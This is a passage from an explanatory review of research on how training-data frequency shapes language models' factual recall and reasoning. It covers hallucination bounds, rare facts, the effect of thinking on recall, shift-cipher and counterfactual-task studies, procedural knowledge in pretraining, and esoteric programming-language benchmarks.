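P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and the other three letters are constants estimated from the data. The curve explained 60% of the variation across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and 74% to 94% within single model families. In its steep middle part, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08.

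Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than its internal representations have separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. In this account, frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. A simpler effect may also contribute. A model can fill a list on a broad topic with ten famous papers, but a narrow topic may not have any.

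### Facts that appear only once

A larger model can't help if the fact isn't in the corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate at which calibrated models can be expected to make up such facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

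Their argument covers arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a rule. A model can learn to add any two numbers, but no rule would tell it that *The Shining* was published in 1977, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two other people have one statement each. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are the only one about their subject, so the estimated chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new is also 20%. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method becomes accurate in large samples.

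Suppose people ask a model for birthdays in the same proportions. About 20% of the questions will be about someone whose birthday was not in the corpus. A base model, one that has not yet been post-trained, imitates text in which the answer to such a question is usually a date. It will therefore give a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 99%,

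error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them that are the only one about their subject, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is a mismatch between the probabilities a model gives and how often things occur in the training text. With 100 million birthday statements, s = 0.2, m = 364 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least

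0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.18, or 18%.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or facts come in several wordings. The bound also needs many possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one (m = 1), so the right-hand side is negative and the bound is useless. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the 2023 bound also becomes uninformative when the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

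Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. Pretraining encourages it, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training can undo it, and a model that replies "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can avoid these errors entirely. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage such replies by scoring them zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can score higher by guessing. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes a way to reduce false statements by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it puts more probability on facts it has learned well.

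In this result, the share of facts seen once serves only to estimate how many were never seen. The result doesn't imply that models forget facts they have seen once, and the bound would be the same for a model that had memorized its whole corpus. The argument also doesn't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which fits the effect of model size that Smith and colleagues found.

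In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models more directly on facts seen only once in training. They used OLMo 2 models, whose training corpus is public, and wrote multiple-choice questions about entities whose names appear exactly once in that corpus. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

| Model size | Accuracy on common entities | Accuracy on entities seen once |
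|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Models therefore seem to retain some information from a single mention, although a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without having learned the fact. The count also misses mentions that use another name.

Ye and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's internal activations. For the smallest model, the probe scored 84% on entities seen once, about the same as on common ones. They conclude that the model had stored many rare facts that it failed to express. This is plausible, but the probe's score (84%) and the model's accuracy (54%) measure different things, so the difference between them is not the share of facts that the model stored but failed to recall.

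### Encoded but not known

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines storage and recall by what a model can answer, because researchers can't look inside closed models. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact when given the passage that leads up to it. The model knows the fact if it can also answer questions about it without the passage.

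The model answers each task eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks that include the original passage. It counts as known if the model passes all four questions that don't include the passage. Two of these are direct questions, where the answer is the item that comes later in the source text, and two are reverse questions, where the answer is the item that comes first.

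One of the facts is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The results below are invented.

| Task | Correct answers out of 8 | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage that leads up to the club's name | 7 | yes |
| Read the passage, then answer a question about the club | 8 | yes |
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 7 | yes |
| The same question in other words | 6 | yes |
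| Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk? | 3 | no |
| The same question in other words | 5 | yes |

This model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, because it failed one of the reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking and graded over 4 million answers. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. The same models failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking, and still failed on 11–12% with thinking. Failures to recall an encoded fact made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and a larger share of stronger models' errors.

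Smaller models more often lacked the fact. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. In larger Gemma models, a larger share of errors came from failed recall. It was therefore reasonable to treat small models' errors as missing knowledge. BLOOM was not among the 13 models, so we don't know how many of its errors on rare facts were failures of recall.

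To compare rare and popular facts, the researchers used page views. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were as follows.

| Source of the facts | Encoded | Of those, known without thinking | Of those, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least viewed fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.0 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

Models thus do worse on rare facts mostly because they fail to recall them, and all the frontier models showed this pattern. Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when tested with direct questions and 74% when tested with reverse questions. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that models have learned the connection in both directions but struggle to produce the answer to reverse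 questions.

Part of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from their definitions, because passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing four out of four. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 81% of the time. Requiring all four passes also widens the gap between popular and rare facts. If the four results were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% per question would produce figures of about 85% and 63%. But a model that fails one question about a fact is probably more likely to fail the others, so the true gap per question is likely to be wider than 7 points.

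The passages, which average 116 words, may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts and didn't allow thinking in the encoding tasks, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The exact percentages depend on these choices, but the main finding is more secure: frontier models can produce most of these facts in a familiar setting and often fail when the setting changes.

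### How thinking helps recall

Thinking can help language models recall facts, such as where Oasis first played, as well as solve mathematics problems step by step. In models trained to use thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts that they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps models find what they have already stored.

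Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps models answer factual questions. They took models whose thinking can be switched on and off and tested them on two sets of 1,000 mostly simple factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, with up to 100 answers per question. Complex questions did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a question into steps is unlikely to be the main explanation.

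Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. A model performs more calculations when it processes more tokens before its answer, even if those tokens are meaningless. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 20.6% without thinking. On EntityQuestions, it answered 55.4% correctly, compared with 45.7%. Using the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into thinking mode can't explain the whole gain.

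Ordinary thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so most of the gain for a single answer may come from computation alone. But over many attempts, filler of any length did worse than ordinary thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the filler's benefit grew until about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The other mechanism is factual priming, in which a model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to recall. With thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from such thinking, removed any that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less.

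Priming can also mislead the model, because it may get the related facts wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given access to web search, checked each fact in its earlier thinking. When all the facts were correct, 41.4% of final answers on SimpleQA-Verified were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that difference could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, and those with false facts still did worse on average. A line fitted to this comparison had a slope of 0.84 for one set and 0.86 for the other, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. Random variation between samples also tends to flatten such a line, so these slopes may overstate the harm. Selecting only thinking with correct facts raised accuracy to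 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and 59.8% on EntityQuestions, a modest gain that relied on web searches to check the facts.

Small models may benefit less from thinking. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about which sources disagree. For example, one web page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. Complete recall requires a model to give both answers and no incorrect ones. Thinking raised complete recall by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.7 to 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. It lowered it by 0.64 points for the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters and by 0.37 points for the one with 4 billion.

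Those two drops amount to about seven and four questions, so they are weak evidence that thinking harms small models, but they do suggest that it helps them little on this test. In two cases that Pan and colleagues examined, a model gave both accounts without thinking but, with thinking, presented only one, as the consensus. This counts as incomplete recall, though a user who wants a single answer might prefer it.

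### Facts outside Wikipedia

Even the least viewed pages in WikiProfile may not be rare in training data, because developers often repeat Wikipedia in that data and other websites copy it. A frontier model that encodes 95% of the facts on these pages could encode a far smaller share of those in local newspapers or old product manuals. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

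Pan and colleagues built their questions from less prominent web pages, which a standard quality filter had rejected. Developers often leave such text out of training data. Even so, Kimi K3, an open model with more than a trillion parameters, gave at least one accepted answer and no incorrect ones on 97.6% of the questions. Kandpal and colleagues' forecast that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters now looks much too pessimistic, although the two results are not directly comparable because the questions differ.

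These facts also appeared outside the rejected pages, however. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers. Many of the facts therefore probably had better coverage than the pages they came from.

Complete recall also varied widely by subject, averaging 38.7% across all the models for people, organizations and events, but only 6.2% for consumer products and services. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of pages supporting the less common account was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete recall. These page counts are only a proxy for each model's training data because they come from a public corpus.

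Smith and colleagues found that models also recalled scholarly references better on topics with more publications. This held for all 38 models they tested, including closed ones. Their test can't distinguish a reference the model never stored from one it stored but failed to produce.

The results on entities seen once in the OLMo 2 corpus come closest to testing truly rare facts. They cover web pages and academic papers, but only models with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions were also all multiple-choice, so a model only had to recognize the answer. None of these studies measures how many facts a frontier model encodes when each appears in only a handful of source documents. Researchers could start measuring this in a large open model such as Olmo 3, because its public corpus would let them find the original passages and count the copies.

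## Common and rare versions of the same task

Recent models can store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked about it from an unfamiliar direction. Similarly, a model may apply a method successfully to a common version of a task but fail on a rare one. In 2023, GPT-4 could often decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places in the alphabet but almost never by moving each letter back 2, although the procedure is the same. Models that think before answering have since closed much of this gap, and AI has solved mathematical problems whose answers were in no training corpus. Familiarity still makes a difference on harder tasks, at least in a 2024 model, the latest that researchers have tested on matched common and rare versions.

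### Three kinds of familiarity

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that because pretraining rewards a model for predicting web text, it should affect performance even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. The paper predicts that models will do better when a task appears often in training text (task frequency) and when the correct answer is itself likely text (output probability). It also predicts that models will sometimes do better when the input is likely text (input probability), though this effect should be weaker.

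A shift cipher is a good test because the rule is simple and some versions are much more common than others. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to "a" after "z". A shift of 13, called rot-13, turns "code" into "pbqr". Decoding it means subtracting 13 from each letter's position in the alphabet and adding 26 if the result is below 1.

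| Letter | Position | Minus 13 | After adding 26 if needed | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 16 | 3 | 3 | c |
| b | 2 | −11 | 15 | o |
| q | 17 | 4 | 4 | d |
| r | 18 | 5 | 5 | e |

Decoding a shift cipher takes the same steps for every shift, but some shifts are much more common than others. People use rot-13, a shift of 13, to hide spoilers in online forums, and it is about 60 times as common in web text as rot-2. A shift of 3 is also common because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half of the rot-13 messages, but under 3% of the messages for each of the 22 less common shifts. It's hard to think of a reason other than familiarity for a shift of 2 to be so much harder than shifts of 1 and 3.

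### How a likely wrong word beats an unlikely right one

A cipher has only one correct decoding, so it may seem odd that the probability of the answer matters. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

P(output) is the model's prior, or how likely the text is before the model takes the coded message into account. P(input | output) is how likely the coded message is given that text. If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, P(input | output) is zero for every output except the right one, so P(output) has no effect. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, P(input | output) is also above zero for some wrong outputs, and one with a high P(output) can score higher than the right one.

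The researchers made the sentence "Well, if they don't code, so be it" by replacing "come" with a less likely word. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate for "pbqr" | P(output) in this sentence | Fit, cipher weakly learned | Product | Fit, cipher well learned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code (right) | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| come (wrong) | 0.200 | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

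The prior in both models favors "come" over "code" by 200 to 1, so "code" is more probable only if it fits the message more than 200 times as well. It fits 45 times as well in the model that is weaker at the cipher and 9,900 times as well in the stronger one. If these are the only two candidates, the weaker model gives "come" a probability of 0.0040/0.0049, or 82%, and the stronger model gives "code" 98%.

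McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it does perform it. They changed one word in each of 100 ordinary sentences and encoded the result in rot-13. When decoding these sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own" and "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others".

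The prior should also have more influence when a model is worse at the cipher. GPT-4's rot-13 answers averaged 3.4 single-character edits from the correct text. For the rarer rot-10, the average was 68.4, and many answers were famous sayings unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

Output probability had large effects on other tasks too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. It put reversed word lists back in order 97% of the time when this produced a normal sentence and 53% when it didn't. Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, since two shifts of 13 go once around the 26-letter alphabet. But GPT-4 did much better when the operation produced English (51%) than when it started from English and produced gibberish (21%).

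Input probability mattered less. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding rot-13 fell from 21% for likely sentences to 11% for unlikely ones, and input probability had no clear effect on several other tasks. The large exception was birthdays, which can't be worked out from a rule. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least mentioned.

The researchers also compared common and rare versions of several other tasks. GPT-4 scored as follows.

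| Task | More common version | Accuracy | Less common version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | descending order | 80% | ascending order | 82% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only 1.5 times as often as ascending order. Model performance differs greatly between the two orders for words but not for numbers, as the frequency account predicts. However, people also find it awkward to recite the alphabet backward and easy to count down, so difficulty may explain part of the contrast.

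These figures don't show the best GPT-4 could do, because the researchers mostly asked for an answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. They claim only that some versions of a task are harder for models than others. Tokenization doesn't explain the errors, however. GPT-4 processes tokens instead of letters, but it correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that were single tokens, so it had the information it needed about letters.

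### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did reasonably well and changed one background assumption in each to create what they call counterfactual tasks. They write a task as a function f_w(x), whose output depends on the input x and a set of assumptions w. A model with a general method for a task should still be able to do it when w changes.

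Their clearest example is addition in other number bases. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also gives 0 and carries 1, making the answer 100. To check that a model had understood the instructions, the researchers also asked it for the number after a given one, such as 28 (which is followed by 30 in base 9).

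| Base | GPT-4 on the comprehension check | Two-digit addition, direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common, so familiarity mattered more than similarity to base 10. Misunderstood instructions could explain only a small part of the errors in base 9. The results in the last column suggest that GPT-4 had already learned most of the method before it saw the 16 examples, which are probably too few to teach carrying from scratch.

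Other tasks gave similar results. The researchers invented ThonPy, a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. On problems where this changes the solution, GPT-4's first attempt was correct 40.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% in ordinary Python. It told legal chess openings from illegal ones with 87.8% accuracy, but with only 53.6% accuracy when the knights and bishops had swapped places, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

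Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changed tasks may simply be harder. For example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and people would need more time in an unfamiliar base too. They also found that models that scored higher on the ordinary tasks mostly scored higher on the changed ones, which would be surprising if the ordinary scores came purely from memory. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, which fits the data better than either extreme.

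Later work uses "counterfactual" in a more demanding sense. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that a true counterfactual question requires the model to infer something hidden first, whereas a base-9 question states the new rule outright. On school-level word problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when the problem stated the change and 68.6% when the model also had to infer a hidden value. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still far from perfect at tracing the long-run consequences of open-ended "what if" premises. This is a much broader ability than following an unusual rule, so the result isn't evidence that current models struggle with base 9.

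### What thinking changed

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to think before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it part of their earlier test. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 47% for the least probable outputs and 92% for the most probable. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's 13% and 51%, but o1's gap is slightly wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38.

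The effect of task frequency almost disappeared in o1, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five pairs of tasks in the study, including acronyms and sorting. Because scores near 100% can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the pairs harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with "i", and they compared the rot-13 and rot-12 ciphers on messages with unlikely answers. On these harder tasks, o1 did better on the common versions.

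Rare versions could also require more thinking tokens to reach similar accuracy. With acronyms, o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters but used far more thinking tokens for the second letters. It also used more for the rare cipher than for the common one, but not for the rare versions in the other three pairs.

Evidence on other recent models is scattered. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which lacks o1's training in thinking, got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right with a shift of 12 in the best of three test settings. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got none right. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models. Their combined accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting, and two Claude models scored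 100% in both conditions. The test had only five items and didn't compare common and rare versions, but it suggests that thinking now removes most errors on a kind of task that GPT-4 had trouble with.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure the prior directly. They use the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, in which the contributions add up:

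log-odds of an answer = log-odds in the prior + evidence from the prompt + noise.

Researchers gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so any preference should come from the model's prior. All three models favored some shifts over others, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters concentrated on one. The researchers suggest this may reflect Caesar's shift of 3, but a general preference for certain numbers, unrelated to ciphers, could produce the same result.

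Recognizing a familiar case can also lead a model to ignore the evidence it is given. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), models answered questions about a language's grammar from sentences paired with English translations. Gemma 4 could name 64% of the 127 languages from ordinary text, and the contents of the supplied sentences made little difference to its answers. When the sentences were in a cipher, it could name none of the languages, and the contents started to matter. With 128 sentence pairs, mismatching the translations lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3.6. These differences are small, but they suggest that the models could work out some grammar from examples and did so less when they could recall the language.

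None of these studies tests a 2026 frontier model on common and rare versions of a task that are hard enough to keep its score well below 100%. The gap between the two versions may now be very small, or it may appear only on harder tasks, as it did with o1.

### Documents that teach a procedure

The improvement on rare versions suggests that models learn general methods as well as individual cases. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that models learn these methods from. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining corpus.

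Removing each document in turn and retraining would be far too expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L(x) is the loss on document x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x) is the direction in which extra training on the document would move the weights. The influence is positive if that change makes the answer more likely.

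Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions on two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
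| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The sample contained answers to some of the mathematical steps, but they had little influence. The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. Documents with a formula or program for calculating slopes were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

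The sample was only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the full corpus, so it may have missed the most influential documents for mathematics. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they did find were clearly relevant. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning data and chose problem types that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Their result therefore concerns simple methods that a model has learned well. It agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that small models learned to calculate slopes for new coordinates once worked examples made up a large enough share of the corpus.

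*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea by training models first on abstract procedural data with no real-world content, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later training in several domains, so some of what models learn about procedures seems to carry over to quite different material.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, asked which tasks follow the statistics of the corpus most closely. They studied the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and, like GPT-J, learned from the Pile. From each test they took pairs of related phrases, with x from the question and y from the answer, and estimated

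P(y | x) = documents containing both x and y / occurrences of x.

They then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the models gave to the same answer phrases, where 1 means that both ranked the phrases in the same order. The correlation was above 0.35 for the trivia questions in TriviaQA and grew with model size. It was weaker for MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

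That fits a distinction between recalled facts and learned procedures, but the evidence on mathematics is thin because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. Coverage can still matter when the correlation is weak. In models with more than 410 million parameters, performance on all four tasks generally rose with the number of related phrase pairs in the corpus. For translation, Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn a transferable skill from relevant text without reproducing its statistics.

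### When more text does not help

Training on a larger corpus doesn't always make a model better at a method, even when the corpus contains more examples of it. Renduchintala and Bhatia, who improved eight of nine weak grammatical patterns by adding targeted examples, also tested whether more ordinary web text would help. They trained the same 124-million-parameter model on corpora of 100 million and 10 billion tokens. The larger corpus raised accuracy on a pattern involving "only" from 20.9% to 57.8%. But accuracy went from 37.2% to 36.2% on the pattern with reflexive pronouns, and from 23.4% to 23.2% on one that combines "there" with words such as "all". Accuracy on the reflexive pattern had been higher at one point in training, then declined.

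A corpus 100 times as large presumably contains about 100 times as many examples of each pattern, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Their share of the text may matter more, as it did in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Or common sentences with a similar form may teach the model a habit that gives the wrong answer here. The study doesn't test either idea.

Adding targeted examples did not always improve accuracy either. For the pattern with "there", replacing 0.01% of the corpus lowered accuracy to 13.2%, while replacing 1% raised it to 51.8%. Accuracy on the one pattern that the examples did not fix, where a pronoun refers to a distant noun, stayed between 46.0% and 49.6% at all three replacement levels tested.

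### Problems with no answer in any corpus

The strongest evidence against a close link between coverage and performance comes from research mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved.

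Every benchmark problem has a known answer, which could have leaked into the training data. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because nobody had a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

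These results show that models can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange solutions from their training data. The training data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI still helped produce one. The results also show that the low arithmetic scores of 2023 are a poor guide to what models can do now. A model that solves almost all of Tier 4 is clearly not limited to calculations with numbers that appear often in its training data, where Razeghi and colleagues found GPT-J strongest.

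Pretraining data can cover a problem's facts, methods and notation in depth without containing its answer. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and the literature contains partial results, equivalent statements and methods from neighboring fields, all in standard notation, but no proof. Ruis and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, where models solved problems with the help of documents that taught a procedure but didn't contain the answer.

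Mathematics also has advantages that many other subjects lack, such as Lean, which can reject wrong steps and so makes long searches practical. Alpöge, an expert, guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). We can't tell from one such success how much the model's prior, the expert's guidance and the automatic checks each contributed.

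Neither result covers a field where few people have written down the methods and the notation is unfamiliar. A model might do well there by transferring methods from elsewhere, or it might fall back on the nearest familiar problem, much as GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl". To find out, researchers would need to compare problems of equal difficulty in a well-documented field and an obscure one, with the same definitions, tools and number of attempts. Programming comes close to allowing this comparison, because a familiar algorithm keeps its logic when written in an esoteric language that hardly anyone uses.

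## Rare programming languages as a test

Researchers can set the same problem in common and rare programming languages and automatically check the programs on the same inputs. This lets them vary coverage of the notation while keeping the problem and the scoring the same, as Redko and colleagues did with CUDA and TVM IR. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems of one benchmark in Python but at most nine in any of five rare languages. When it worked as a coding agent that could edit files, run programs and react to the results, it solved nearly every problem in four of those languages.

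### One task, two languages

This Python program reads two digits, such as "23", and prints their sum:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

Here is a program for the same task in Brainfuck, a language that Urban Müller created in 1993:

```
,>++++++[<-------->-],[<+>-]<.
```

Brainfuck has eight commands and no variables. Its memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-` raise or lower the current cell by one. A comma reads a character into the current cell, a full stop prints the cell as a character, and square brackets repeat the commands between them until the current cell is zero. Computers store characters as codes, so a program reads the character "2" as the number 50.

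| Code | Effect | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | read "2" | 50 | 0 |
| `>++++++` | move to cell 1 and add 6 | 50 | 6 |
| `[<-------->-]` | subtract 8 from cell 0, six times | 2 | 0 |
| `,` | read "3" | 2 | 51 |
| `[<+>-]` | add cell 1 to cell 0, one unit at a time | 53 | 0 |
| `<.` | go back to cell 0 and print character 53, which is "5" | 53 | 0 |

The Brainfuck program only works for sums below 10. Given "99", it prints the letter B, while the Python program prints 18. Larger numbers need much longer code, because a cell can't hold a value above 255. Brainfuck is therefore laborious as well as rare, which makes the results below harder to interpret.

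### Answering from the documentation

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests five models on 80 short problems in five esoteric languages. The problems range from printing a greeting to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and a program has to pass all six of a problem's test cases. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each language.

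The repository counts below include only GitHub projects whose owners tagged them with the language's name. Each score is the best that any model reached with any prompting method.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | eight commands acting on a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
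| Befunge-98 | commands on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | the script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

Python has about 340 times as many tagged repositories as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* put the gap in training data at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so these figures are only rough guides to how much of each language the models were trained on.

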